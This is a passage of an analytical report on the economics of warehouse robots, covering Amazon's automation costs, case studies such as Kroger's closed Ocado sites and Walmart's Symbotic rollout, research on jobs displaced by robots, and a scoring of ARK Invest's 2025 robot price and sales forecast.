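The cost per human-equivalent hour does better because it explains why Amazon automated carrying first, which needed little help from people and was much the same job in every building. But it takes the existing tasks as given, so an analyst using it in 2012 might have looked for a machine that could walk the aisles and grab products.

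The total cost per item across a whole building fits the record best, because it includes the redesign and the attendants and spreads their cost over the number of items handled. At Stone Mountain, for example, displacing 1,600 jobs at $52,500 each would save $84 million a year. If the warehouse handled a million items every day, as many as Kent can, that would be 23 cents an item, not far from the 30 cents in the leaked plan. If Amazon required the retrofit to pay for itself within two years, it could spend up to $168 million, or less if the new equipment added running costs.

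Even this measure wouldn't have predicted when the changes would happen or that employment would triple. The timing depended on how many buildings Amazon could open or convert in a year and on failures like Blue Jay, while total employment depended on order volume.

### Why other companies may not follow

Amazon designs, tests and makes robots at a 350,000-square-foot site in Westborough, Massachusetts. It therefore doesn't pay a supplier's markup on those machines, and it can apply what it learns in one warehouse to all the others. Most companies have to buy robots at market prices and pay an integrator to install them.

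Amazon also has more than 3,000 corporate and engineering employees who mostly work on developing its robotics and automation. If each costs $250,000 a year, the department costs about $750 million a year, less than a fifth of the projected average annual saving of $4.2 billion. A retailer one-hundredth the size with the same saving per item would save $42 million a year, which would pay for only 168 employees and leave nothing for robots. The economist Daron Acemoglu told The New York Times that nobody else has the same incentive to automate, but he predicted that the methods would spread once Amazon made them profitable.

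Amazon's robots could spread in two ways without other companies building their own. In his letter to shareholders, Jassy raised the possibility of making robots for industrial customers. Amazon also recently began offering its supply chain to other businesses, and Procter & Gamble and 3M are among the first large customers. A company that sends its goods through Amazon's warehouses can automate part of its work without buying a robot, and a survey of its own sites would record no robots.

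## Testing the estimates against other warehouse operators

Amazon automated its warehouses while its orders were growing quickly, so it could expect to keep the machines busy. Other companies have had to guess how many orders would come. The American grocer Kroger guessed too high and closed three robotic warehouses in 2026, although a fourth warehouse with the same technology ran above its design capacity.

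### Choosing cases without favouring successes

Companies publish more about automation that works than about automation that fails. Suppose 100 companies install robots and half the projects succeed. If 60% of the successes but only 10% of the failures lead to a published case study, a reader will find 30 successes and 5 failures, and may conclude that 86% of projects succeed.

Choosing projects by when they began instead of how they turned out can reduce this bias. In all the cases below, a company had announced by the end of 2024 that a named supplier's robots would work in its American warehouses. Each project has therefore had nearly two years or more to fail. The list is far from complete, and the rule excludes projects that nobody announced.

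It does catch the GIANT Company, another grocer, which opened a robotic warehouse in Philadelphia in 2021. The site had nearly 70 robots and more than 120 workers, and GIANT expected it to fill up to 15,000 online orders a week. Warehouse Automation's *Why GIANT Is Shutting Down Its AutoStore E-Commerce Hub* contrasts the site's closure with the confident press coverage of its launch. Anyone who collected case studies in 2021 would probably have counted the site as a success.

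### Kroger's bet on online orders

Ocado, a British company, designs automated grocery warehouses and runs them for supermarkets. Robots move across the top of a grid of stacked crates, fetch the crates needed for each order and bring them to stations where orders are assembled. Supermarkets pay an upfront fee and a continuing fee based on installed capacity, so they owe about the same whether the site is busy or quiet.

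In May 2018, Kroger agreed to identify up to 20 sites within three years and to compensate Ocado if Kroger didn't commit to the target capacity (Ocado, 2018). The detailed contract that October set a target of about two years from each order to opening (Ocado, 2018). On that schedule, all 20 sites would have opened by about the end of 2023.

The first site opened in Monroe, Ohio, in April 2021, only a few months later than the schedule implied, so construction time doesn't explain much of what followed. When it opened, Kroger had committed to just 11 sites, and it told investors it would see how business went before announcing more. It stopped adding sites in 2023, and eight eventually opened.

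Each site needed a lot of customers. Kroger projected yearly sales of $80 million to $100 million per module at full capacity, according to the trade publication Supermarket News. Monroe has seven modules, so it would need to sell $560 million to $700 million of groceries a year to fill them, about as much as 20 stores sell. Warehouse Automation's *Kroger thinks using automation is more efficient than investing in stores* reports that Kroger's executives expected a site to need only 60% as much capital and labour as those stores, to make a profit by its third year and to match the stores' profit rate by its fourth. On those figures, a site that reached only 60% of its planned sales would use as much capital per dollar of sales as ordinary stores.

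Grocery Dive reported that Kroger's digital sales had doubled to more than $10 billion in 2020, during the pandemic, and that Kroger expected them to double again by the end of 2023. They still hadn't doubled by fiscal 2025, when Kroger had just over $16 billion of online sales. (The comparison is approximate, because the 2020 figure included digital advertising.) Twenty sites as large as Monroe would have needed $11 billion to $14 billion in sales, or most of Kroger's online sales nationwide.

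### The closures and the reasons given

In November 2025, Kroger (2025) announced that it would close its sites in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, leaving five open. Kroger's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025) put the cost at about $2.6 billion and attributed it both to these closures and to the rest of the automated network "not meeting financial expectations".

Kroger later gave the full-year charge as $2.5 billion. Kroger's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes a $350 million payment to Ocado in this charge. Calcbench's *Two Tales of Disclosing Automation Costs* (2026) describes the charge and the payment as separate costs of leaving the partnership, but Kroger hasn't left. Without the payment, the charge averages about $270 million for each of the eight sites that opened. Kroger first priced the Monroe site at $50 million, though it warned in 2019 that the site would cost more. The average and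 the Monroe price aren't fully comparable, because the network also includes delivery depots.

Kroger paid Ocado $350 million to leave early. According to Ocado's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025), the payment mainly replaced future capacity fees at the three closed sites and at a planned one in Charlotte, North Carolina, that Kroger cancelled. The three closures would cut Ocado's fee income by about $50 million in 2026, so the payment equalled roughly seven years of those fees.

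On Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), interim chief executive Ron Sargent said that customers increasingly wanted speed, which Kroger could offer by picking orders in stores near their homes. Orders delivered within two hours had grown by more than 30% in a year, while all online sales grew 17%. Sargent also said that spending on fulfilment centres had left too little for new stores. Earlier that year, Grocery Dive reported him saying that sites did better where demand was strong and dense than where it was sparse and customers were slow to sign up. The Florida site was an extreme case, since Kroger had almost no stores in the state and had to win nearly all its customers from scratch.

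The retail analyst Neil Saunders, quoted in CoStar's *Kroger to accelerate store openings as it moves fulfillment to retail locations*, thought the pandemic had led Kroger to expect far more online shopping than took place.

The Detroit site is the best evidence that the machines weren't the problem. It handled 50% more than its original design capacity, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Ocado delivers strong growth as technology solutions powers EBITDA surge*, and Kroger ordered another module for it. The throughput figure appears to come from Ocado, which has an interest in making the technology look good, but Kroger's order supports it.

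Kroger expects the closures and more delivery from stores to add about $400 million to its operating profit in 2026. An analyst on the call suggested that some of this gain might come from lower depreciation, so the three sites weren't necessarily wasting $400 million a year. If Kroger had written off $2.15 billion of equipment with 15 years of life left, depreciation would fall by about $140 million a year without any change in how it fills orders.

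The supplier's accounts are even easier to misread. Revenue rose 54% in Ocado's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), but only 1% without the effects of closures by Kroger and the Canadian grocer Sobeys. A forecaster who used revenue to measure adoption would have mistaken the effects of cancelled contracts for rapid growth, when the average number of modules in operation fell from 122 to 115. Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) reports that Kroger's next site, in Phoenix, has also been delayed by two years.

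### What unused capacity costs

Order volume matters so much because many warehouse costs are fixed. For example, a hypothetical warehouse that can fill two million orders a year spends $16 million a year on equipment, the building, capacity fees and a minimum staff, regardless of volume. Each order adds $4 for labour and packaging. Picking the same order in a store costs $15.

| Capacity used | Fixed cost per order | Total cost per order | Compared with picking in a store |
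|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.00 | $12.00 | $3.00 cheaper |
| 75% | $10.70 | $14.70 | $0.30 cheaper |
| 50% | $16.00 | $20.00 | $5.00 dearer |
| 25% | $32.00 | $36.00 | $21.00 dearer |

Halving the number of orders doubles the fixed cost per order. The increase may be slightly smaller, because a manager can close part of the building or cut a shift. The warehouse breaks even with the stores at 73% of capacity.

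If robotic equipment accounted for half of the fixed cost and its price halved, the half-empty warehouse's total cost would fall from $20 to $16 per order, still more than the store's $15. The hourly cost formula gives the same result if the scheduled hours include only hours when there are orders to fill, but forecasters often instead enter the hours a robot could run.

Sparse demand also raises the cost of delivery. Kroger's vans hold up to 20 orders, and in 2021 its drivers earned at least $18.45 an hour, according to Grocery Dive. At that wage, a driver who delivers 20 orders in six hours costs about $5.50 per order. If the houses are farther apart and the round takes nine hours, the cost is $8.30. Warehouse robots can't reduce this extra cost, which would cancel nearly all of the saving from a full warehouse in the invented example.

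### Walmart's existing flow of goods

Walmart has worked with Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, since 2017. In 2022, the companies agreed to put Symbotic's systems in all 42 of Walmart's regional distribution centres over at least eight years, or about five a year. The robots store cases of goods and stack them on pallets for delivery to Walmart's shops.

These centres already supplied thousands of stores so, unlike Kroger at its Florida site, Walmart didn't need to find new customers to keep the robots in use. It could also convert one building at a time while the others kept operating.

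In 2023, Walmart told investors that automation would serve about 65% of its stores by early 2026 and could cut the average cost of handling a unit by about 20%. By late 2025, it reported that about 60% of its American stores received some freight from automated centres. That suggests conversion was close to schedule, although a store counts even if most of its goods come from a manual warehouse. The share of stores served also doesn't show whether unit handling costs fell by the projected 20%.

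The financial record is hard to interpret because Walmart also owns part of its supplier, Symbotic. Calcbench reports that Walmart sold its robotics business to Symbotic in 2025 and pledged a further $520 million, mainly to develop systems that assemble online orders at stores. Kroger is also moving more of its orders to stores.

Walmart then reported $2.12 billion of "other losses" for a single quarter, mainly because Symbotic's share price fell. Symbotic itself lost only $91 million in the whole of fiscal 2025, on revenue of $2.25 billion, so its losses were too small to support Calcbench's account that Walmart was bearing part of them. Neither the share price, which reflects what investors expect Symbotic to earn, nor Symbotic's 26% revenue growth measures whether the robots save Walmart money. Symbotic's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) lists its dependence on Walmart as a risk,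 so its sales are weak evidence of whether other retailers want the system.

### Adding robots to a working warehouse

A company can also put a few robots into a building it already runs. GXO, which operates warehouses for other companies, signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024 to use Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, at a site near Atlanta that handles clothing for Spanx. GXO pays for the robots as a service instead of buying them. Digit takes plastic totes from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor.

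Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. That is roughly 270 a day over about 17 months of five-day weeks. A person moving four totes a minute could move that many in a little over an hour. The average may hide a slow start and busier later months, and the total doesn't show how often people had to intervene. Still, it is better evidence that a humanoid can do one commercial task than that it can replace a full-time worker.

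The logistics company DHL signed a $15 million agreement in January 2022 for Stretch, Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot, and began using it commercially in 2023. In May 2025, the two companies signed a memorandum for 1,000 more robots and said Stretch could unload up to 700 boxes an hour. That speed is a maximum reported by companies with an interest in the result, and a memorandum is weaker evidence than robots at work. The second, much larger agreement is still a good sign, because DHL had used the robots for two years and knew what they cost to run.

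Neither project required a new building or new customers. If a client leaves, the operator can return or move the robots, whereas Kroger had to pay to abandon its sites. The drawback is that Digit and Stretch do few tasks and leave nearly all the other work in the warehouse unchanged.

### Volume as the dividing line

| Case | Cost known in advance | Use achieved | Tasks covered | Time from contract to scale | Outcome |
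|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroger and Ocado | Partly; fees set by contract, but first site cost more than announced | Low at closed sites; 50% above design in Detroit | Storing and fetching groceries | Eight of 20 planned sites in seven years | Three closed, five kept |
| GIANT | Unclear | Unclear; planned for 15,000 orders a week | Storing and fetching groceries | Stayed at one site | Closure |
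| Walmart and Symbotic | Long-term contract; cost per site unclear | About 60% of stores receive some automated freight | Storing cases and building pallets | Eight years or more planned for 42 centres | Expanding |
| GXO and Digit | Service contract; price unclear | About 270 totes a day on average | Moving totes | One site in the first 17 months | Still in use in late 2025 |
| DHL and Stretch | $15 million initial agreement | Up to 700 boxes an hour | Unloading boxes | Over three years to a plan for 1,000 more | Expanding |

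The volume of work relative to capacity distinguishes these cases better than the price of the robots does. The strongest evidence is from Kroger, which used the same technology at every site, then expanded in Detroit and closed in Florida. Neither robot prices nor task coverage explains that difference.

GIANT doesn't fit this explanation well, because it built in a dense city where its delivery service was reportedly over capacity when the warehouse opened. Orders may have fallen after the pandemic, or customers may have wanted faster delivery, but we can't tell without figures for the site. Existing demand therefore doesn't guarantee success if that demand might not last.

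Five cases can't establish a general rule. Two of them ended in closures, and a variable that picked out two cases at random would have a one in ten chance of matching those two. An analyst who tried five unrelated variables would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Kroger and GIANT both had uncertain volume, but both also delivered groceries to homes from large fixed installations. Kroger's own comparison avoids some of these problems, but its executives explained the results afterwards and didn't publish each site's orders and costs.

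A forecaster should separate the orders a company already has from those it hopes to win. If existing orders would fill only half of a planned warehouse, this means calculating its costs at half capacity and giving a separate probability that the remaining orders arrive.

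## Converting robot adoption into displaced work

To forecast how many jobs robots will displace, a forecaster needs to know more than how many robots companies will buy and how busy the robots will be. The number of jobs also depends on how much the companies produce and how much they would have produced without the robots.

### Output times labour per unit

The number of workers a company needs is

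workers = output × labour per unit,

where labour per unit is the number of worker-years it takes to make or handle one unit. If robots cut labour per unit by 20%, the company needs 20% fewer workers for the same output. But if output grows by 25%, employment returns to where it started, and faster growth raises it. Displacement is therefore

(output × labour per unit) without robots − (output × labour per unit) with robots.

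Output can differ between the two cases because robots lower costs, which lets a company cut its prices and sell more. The extra sales rarely make up for all the lost work. Suppose labour is 40% of a company's costs. Saving 20% of that labour cuts total costs by 8%, or perhaps 5% after paying for the robots. To replace the lost work, customers would have to buy 25% more in response to a 5% price cut, which implies a price elasticity of about −4.4. Demand for a whole industry's product is rarely that sensitive, although a single company can also take sales from its rivals.

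### Layoffs, hires not made, shorter hours and changed tasks

Layoffs, the most visible form of displacement, may be the least common in warehouses because many workers leave each year anyway. If 30% of a warehouse's workers leave annually, it can shrink its workforce by 30% in a year by not replacing them. The job losses then fall on people it would otherwise have hired, who don't know they were affected.

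Shorter hours don't show up in headcounts. If 100 employees go from 40 hours a week to 38, the company has cut the work of five full-time jobs but still employs 100 people.

Displaced work is harder to identify when robots change people's tasks. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that automation at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, has given people more monitoring, maintenance and fault-finding to do. If the new tasks take as many hours as the old ones, the robots have changed the job but displaced no work overall. *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a study that found 40% fewer serious injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement.

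Nusca reports that Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, has said robots will replace tasks rather than long-serving workers. Even if that is true for every current employee, robots could still displace a lot of work. He also told Fortune (2025) that a highly automated warehouse could still employ a thousand people or more. If a warehouse employs a thousand people but would have employed two thousand without the robots, the robots have displaced half the jobs.

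### Amazon's projection for 2033

According to a leaked projection that apicciano relays and Amazon disputes, the company would sell twice as many products by 2033 and avoid more than 600,000 hires. Without further automation, its US workforce would therefore have to grow from almost 1.2 million to about 1.8 million. Robots would reduce the number of workers needed by a third, so the workforce would stay at its current size.

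Doubling sales would take 2.4 million workers at the 2025 level of labour per item. The projection therefore implies that labour per item would fall by 25% even without more robots, perhaps because of better software, or because Amazon doesn't need twice as many office staff to sell twice as much. Attributing the whole difference between 2.4 million and 1.2 million to robots would double the estimate of displaced work.

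The next table keeps both reductions in labour per item and changes only the volume.

| Volume in 2033 | Workers needed without more robots | Workers needed with them | Displaced | Change in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 1.35 million | 0.9 million | 450,000 | −300,000 |
| 2 times | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 600,000 | none |
| 3 times | 2.7 million | 1.8 million | 900,000 | +600,000 |

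Robots displace the most work in the case where Amazon hires the most people. Tripling is plausible, since it would take eight years at the 15% growth in unit sales that Amazon reported in early 2026. However, the table assumes that Amazon adds robots in step with its orders. If volume tripled but Amazon could build only enough automation to displace the planned 600,000 jobs, it would need 2.1 million workers.

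### Evidence from US regions

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. There were 722 zones, according to MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* The researchers estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its original mix of industries and how quickly each industry adopted robots, so a zone with many car factories had high exposure. They used the industries' adoption rates in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, to avoid confusing the effect of robots with problems specific to American industries.

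Their model divides the effect on employment in an industry into three parts:

d ln *L*ᵢ = −d*θ*ᵢ/(1 − *θ*ᵢ) + (1/*α*) d ln *Y* − (*σ* + 1/*α* − 1) d ln *P*ᵢ.

Here *L*ᵢ is employment in industry *i*, *θ*ᵢ is the share of its tasks that robots can do, *Y* is the area's total output and *P*ᵢ is the price of the industry's product. The constant *α* is the weight of these tasks in production, as opposed to buildings and other capital, and *σ* measures how readily buyers switch between industries' products. The first term is the displacement. If the share of tasks robots can do rises from 20% to 21%, this term is −0.01/0.8, a loss of about 1.25% of jobs. The second term adds jobs when the area's total output grows, and the third adds them when the industry's product gets cheaper and buyers switch to it.

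The losses were larger than the gains. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that were lost because local people had less to spend.

The national effect is smaller because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from profits. Employment falls by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fall by 0.42%. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. The researchers observed the local differences, but the national estimates are less certain because they also depend on a model of trade between zones.

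The local result is fairly robust. The zones most exposed to robots were not doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and the result doesn't depend on the car industry, which had 38% of the robots. Other kinds of machinery and computing had no similar effect. The main remaining risk is that something else affected the same industries in Europe and America and also led them to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this risk. They tested for several such causes and found none that explained the result.

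### Evidence from Japan

Adachi and colleagues, whose study of Japanese robot prices supplied the elasticity of −1.54, found the opposite effect on jobs. When an industry's robot prices fell by 1%, its employment rose by 0.44%. Its output rose by about 0.62%, so labour per unit of output fell by roughly 0.2%. The output data cover slightly different years and have a wide margin of error, but the results suggest that robots saved labour and that sales grew enough for employment to rise anyway.

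I doubt that cheaper robots alone caused this growth. When the researchers excluded electrical machinery, which has poor price data, a 1% fall in robot prices went with a 0.26% fall in the price of the industry's products. Robots are only a small share of production costs, so a 1% saving on them could not cut product prices by nearly that much. The researchers therefore treat a falling robot price as a sign that robots were also becoming more capable. Industries whose robots improved fastest may have been improving in other ways too, although the study controls for several of these.

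The researchers also compared local areas, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised the number of people employed by 1.9%, cut average hours by 1.9% and raised hourly wages by 4.0%. Total hours of work therefore hardly changed, although anyone counting only jobs would conclude that robots had created work.

Population in these areas rose by 1.8%, almost as much as employment, so the share of people in work didn't change significantly. Some of the new jobs may have gone to people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere in Japan, which would make the national gain smaller than the local one.

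### Evidence from occupations and companies

In *Robots and Wage Polarization*, Adachi (2024) used Japanese robot prices to study American wages between 1990 and 2007. Adachi used the prices that Japanese makers charged countries other than the United States, so that American demand would not distort them. Adachi then matched each use of robots, such as welding, to 324 occupations using the O*NET job database's search engine.

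A 10% fall in robot costs was associated with 1.2% lower wages in production and transport occupations. The paper's introduction instead describes the 1.2% as a change in annual wage growth, which would be a far larger effect. The elasticity of substitution between robots and workers was about 3 in production and material-moving jobs, so if robots became 10% cheaper relative to workers, employers would use about 37% more robots per worker. In other occupations the elasticity was close to 1.

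Wages matter for measuring displacement because people may keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Adachi estimates that robots raised the ratio of high to middle wages by 6.4% but raised total real income by only 0.2 percentage points, with most of that gain going to profits.

Adachi and colleagues also studied Japan's temporary tax break, using records of individual manufacturers. Employment at these companies rose significantly within one to three years of their first recorded robot purchase. The tax analysis found that robot purchases raised sales about 2.7 times as much as employment in percentage terms, so each yen of sales needed less labour. Unlike earlier studies of France and Spain, the study found no fall in the number of production workers.

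This is some of the best company-level evidence because the tax change came from outside the companies. But the tax break also covered other advanced equipment and software, so the growth attributed to robots may have come from those purchases.

### Why the results differ

A company that adopts robots can add workers even as employment in its industry falls. Suppose two companies each make 100,000 units a year with 100 workers. One buys robots, cuts its labour per unit by 25% and lowers its prices. Its sales rise to 160,000 units, which it needs 120 workers to make. Its rival's sales fall to 60,000 units, which need only 60 workers. The company with robots has added 20 workers, but total employment at the two companies has fallen from 200 to 180. A researcher who compares the two companies will find that robots greatly increase employment, partly because the company without robots lost jobs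 to the one with them.

A regional study includes rivals in the same area but misses those elsewhere. It also includes effects on other industries, which can gain or lose jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found job losses in local services, while a German study by Dauth and colleagues, summarised in the Japanese research, found fewer manufacturing jobs but more service jobs.

In the researchers' 2022 paper, cheaper robots had no clear effect on Japan's exports, and the extra demand came from within Japan. The paper therefore doesn't support export demand as an explanation for the difference between Japan and America. In a 2021 column republished by the research institute RIETI, the researchers had suggested that exports might have offset the displacement in Japan. This was plausible because a country that sells its cars abroad can expand without saturating its own market.

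The effect on employment also depends on whether robots become cheaper or learn to do new tasks. A cheaper version of a robot that a factory already uses lowers costs without taking over any new tasks, so it will tend to raise employment. A robot that can do a new task displaces the people who did it. Studies based on robot prices may capture a different mixture of these two effects than studies based on the number of robots. Forecasts for embodied AI mostly concern new tasks, so I expect embodied AI to displace more workers than the Japanese price results suggest.

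These studies cover different robots and workplaces. The American regional results come mainly from industrial arms in factories before 2007. Japanese companies often kept their employees for life and could move them to other work. None of the studies measures what happens when a mobile robot enters a warehouse.

### Why a jobs-per-robot ratio doesn't transfer

Multiplying a forecast of robot sales by 3.3 jobs per robot can give implausibly high estimates of displaced work. Amazon, for example, has more than a million robots and, according to 凤凰网, over 1.5 million employees. At 3.3 jobs per robot, its robots would have displaced at least 3.3 million jobs, more than twice its workforce. At the ratio of two jobs for every three robots estimated earlier for Shreveport, they would have displaced about 670,000.

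Even the sign of the ratio differs between countries. On the measure Adachi and colleagues use to compare the two, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local employment by 1.7% in the United States (17 jobs per robot) and raised it by 1.9% in Japan (19 jobs per robot). The American loss is larger than Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of six jobs per robot, presumably because it also counts people who moved away.

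Suppose manufacturers sell 1.5 million humanoids in 2030, which Denain and Rivière think is achievable if demand jumps. Multiplying by 3.3 gives about 5 million jobs lost, and multiplying by the Japanese figure gives more than 28 million jobs gained. Both numbers are meaningless, because they would be right only if a humanoid did as much work as a welding arm in a car factory and affected prices, wages and local spending in the same way.

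It is safer to start with hours of work. Under the picking station's conditions, a robot does 2,520 human-equivalent hours a year and needs 800 hours of an attendant's time, for a net saving of 1,720 hours. That is 0.86 of a full-time job, or half as much with one shift instead of two. If 18% of the humanoids went to factories and warehouses, as in the first half of 2026, they would do the work of about 230,000 people:

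1,500,000 × 0.18 × 0.86 ≈ 232,000.

This figure is also rough, because buyers, speeds and attendance could all change by 2030, but each assumption is stated, so a forecaster can replace it. The figure is the labour saved at a given output, so displacement would be lower if the robots made extra sales possible.

### What official warehouse figures show

In official statistics for transportation and warehousing, hours rose faster than output for most of the past decade. We might expect output to have risen faster if robots had displaced a lot of warehouse work. The next table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics series *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing*, *Real Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing* and *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing*.

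| US warehousing and storage | 2010 | 2014 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (2017 = 100) | 62 | 73 | 185 | 181 |
| Hours worked (billions) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 3.69 | 3.62 |
| Output (2017 = 100) | 65 | 87 | 115 | 105 |
| Output per hour (2017 = 100) | 103 | 123 | 66 | 61 |

From 2014 to 2024, warehouse output rose by 21% and hours worked by 142%, so labour per unit of output doubled. Amazon alone added hundreds of thousands of robots in those years. Taken literally, these figures would mean that warehouses with robots need twice as much labour to do the same job.

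A better explanation is that warehouse work changed. Warehouses used to send pallets of goods to shops, where customers picked out single items and carried them home. Now warehouse workers pick many of those items. Mandel (2020) estimates that unpaid shopping time per person, excluding groceries and petrol, fell by 27% between 2007 and 2018. This saved Americans 10.5 billion hours in 2018, more than four times the total hours worked in warehousing that year. Official figures don't count this saved time as warehouse output.

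The statistics also record much of the benefit in a different industry. When a shop's sales move online, the sale still counts as retail output, but the work moves to a warehouse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expanded Retail Sector* tests how much this matters by adding every hour worked in transport and warehousing to retail's hours. Retail productivity grew by 2.6% a year between 2007 and 2019 without those hours, and by 2.0% with them. The two sectors together therefore became more productive, even though measured warehouse productivity was almost the same in 2019 as in 2007.

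In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' more recent *Warehousing and Storage* figures, which run to November 2026, output per hour fell by 1.7% in 2023 and 1.0% in 2024, then rose by 1.3% in 2025. The June figures had put the 2023 fall at 5.4%, so revisions can be larger than the changes themselves. Employment has been roughly flat since 2022 and was 1,836,400 in November 2026, slightly below August's level.

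Flat employment could be an early sign of displacement, especially since Amazon's orders are growing quickly. It could also mean that warehouses hired too many people during the pandemic. The 160,000 hires that Amazon's team hoped to avoid by 2027 equal about 9% of the industry's employment, or 3% a year. Warehouse employment rose by 20% in 2021 and fell by 4% in 2023, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed among other changes.

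Some of the work is missing from these figures. Warehouses often use workers from staffing firms, as Staffing Industry Analysts note, and official statistics count them as employees of the firm that pays them. The warehouse industry's headcount therefore falls when a warehouse replaces its own staff with agency workers, even without any automation, and doesn't change when robots replace agency workers.

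Researchers could get better evidence by comparing warehouses that adopt robots with similar ones that don't. In both groups, they would record all paid hours per item handled before and after the robots arrive, including the hours of agency workers and technicians, and compare the changes. The warehouses would need a similar mix of goods and order sizes, because picking toothbrushes one at a time takes far more labour per item than moving a pallet of them.

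## Scoring forecasts whose dates have passed

Old forecasts are a good test of forecasting methods because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Several forecasters published forecasts for the 2025 robot market, and the data for that year are now available.

Scoring a forecast starts with its first version and date, since later versions often differ. The outcome data need to use the same definition of a robot and the same kind of price as the forecast. The next step is to work out what a simple trend would have predicted from the data available at the time. A forecast that does worse than the trend has added nothing, however good its reasoning sounds. The last step is to split the error into parts. The predicted price may have been wrong, buyers may have responded to the price less than expected, or the change may just be late.

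### ARK's forecast for 2025

ARK Invest's *Industrial Robot Cost Decline* (2017) predicted that the price of an industrial robot would fall by roughly 65% by 2025, to less than $11,000 in 2015 dollars. ARK extended an experience curve with a learning rate of about 50%. It considered the Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) forecast of $24,000 far too cautious. BCG expected the cost of materials to slow the decline, but ARK thought 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75%.

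ARK Invest first showed its sales forecast only in a chart. In late 2018, *ARK Disrupt Issue 148* (2018) put sales at about 4.3 million robots in 2025, up from 380,000 in 2017. In January 2019, ARK lowered the 2025 forecast to 3.4 million in an update to Korus (2017), *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*.

The price forecast stayed at about $11,000, although on an experience curve a fifth fewer sales should mean a higher price. The price forecast also doesn't fit the sales forecast. Growth to 3.4 million robots a year would have more than quadrupled the total ever made, which at a 50% learning rate would have cut the price from the $28,000 ARK gave for 2018 to about $6,000.

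Retelling can distort a forecast too. Edwards (2022), in *Industrial robot costs to drop by half in the next three years*, repeated ARK's prediction that costs would fall 50–60% by 2025. ARK had expected that fall to take much longer than the three years in the headline.

ARK used the ISO definition of an industrial robot, as the IFR does, so its sales forecast is easy to score. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025. ARK had forecast 3.4 million, 5.7 times as many. Sales had grown by an average of 12.8% a year in the ten years to 2017, and extending that rate to 2025 would have given 1 million, 1.7 times the actual number.

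The IFR's figures give an average price of about $31,000 per robot in 2024. For 2025, ABI Research's *Global Robotics Market Outlook* puts revenue from industrial robots at $17.4 billion. Dividing this by all 600,000 robots gives $29,000, but ABI Research separately lists collaborative robots, which can work beside people without a cage. These made up nearly 12% of installations in 2024, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026). If their share was the same in 2025, the other robots cost about $33,000 each.

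The best estimate for 2025 is therefore still about $31,000, or $23,000 in 2015 dollars. That is twice ARK's figure and slightly below BCG's.

A single cheap model can't show whether a forecast of the average price was right. In 2018, ARK Invest pointed to a $7,000 arm on Kickstarter. A few months later, its *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* cited a two-armed robot that UC Berkeley researchers thought they could build for $5,000, and suggested that ARK's price forecast might not be aggressive enough. But most buyers kept choosing much more expensive machines.

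### Which of ARK's assumptions failed

ARK assumed that prices would follow a steep experience curve, that buyers would respond strongly to them, and that integration would get cheaper too.

ARK's learning rate was nearly right on one measure, the average price per robot. I-Connect007's *Global Industrial Robot Sales Doubled Over the Past Five Years* gives a market value of $16.2 billion for 2017, and Bauer (2018), in *Foreword*, gives sales of about 381,000 robots, so the average price was $42,500. By 2025, it had fallen by 44% after inflation while cumulative output roughly doubled, which implies a learning rate of about 43%. ARK still got the price badly wrong, partly because its starting price of $28,000 was far below the IFR's average.

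However, China's share of installations rose from 36% to 59% over the same period, which added more cheap robots to the average. The North American prices examined earlier imply a learning rate of only about 13%.

ARK expected sales to rise ninefold as the price fell from $28,000 to $11,000, which implies a price elasticity of about −2.3. We can separate the price error from the demand error by asking what ARK would have predicted if it had known how far prices would fall:

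forecast ÷ outcome = (forecast ÷ sales predicted from the true price) × (sales predicted from the true price ÷ outcome).

The first factor is the error from price and the second is the error from demand.

| Price measure | Real fall, 2017–2025 | Sales predicted from that fall | Error from price | Error from demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 44% | 1.5 million | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
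| North American average | 14% | 540,000 | 6.3 times | 0.9 times |

ARK's learning rate and elasticity can't both have been right. If the world average is the right measure, ARK's price and demand assumptions contributed about equally to the overshoot. If the North American average is better, the price error accounts for all of it.

Both were probably too high. Much of the fall in the world average price came from a shift towards cheaper robots, so the learning rate for comparable machines was well below 43%. At the elasticity of −1.54 that Adachi and colleagues estimated for Japan, even a fall in price to $11,000 would have raised sales to only about 1.6 million robots. Total spending on robots also rose much less than ARK expected, from $16.2 billion in 2017 to $16.7 billion in 2024, which is a fall after inflation.

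The assumption about integration is harder to test. In 2018, ARK put the cost of getting a robot running at roughly $100,000, split fairly evenly between the robot, the programming and engineering, and the safety barriers. A $17,000 drop in the price of the robot alone would have cut the total by 17%. That would hardly have increased sales ninefold, so ARK's forecast depended on the other costs falling too.

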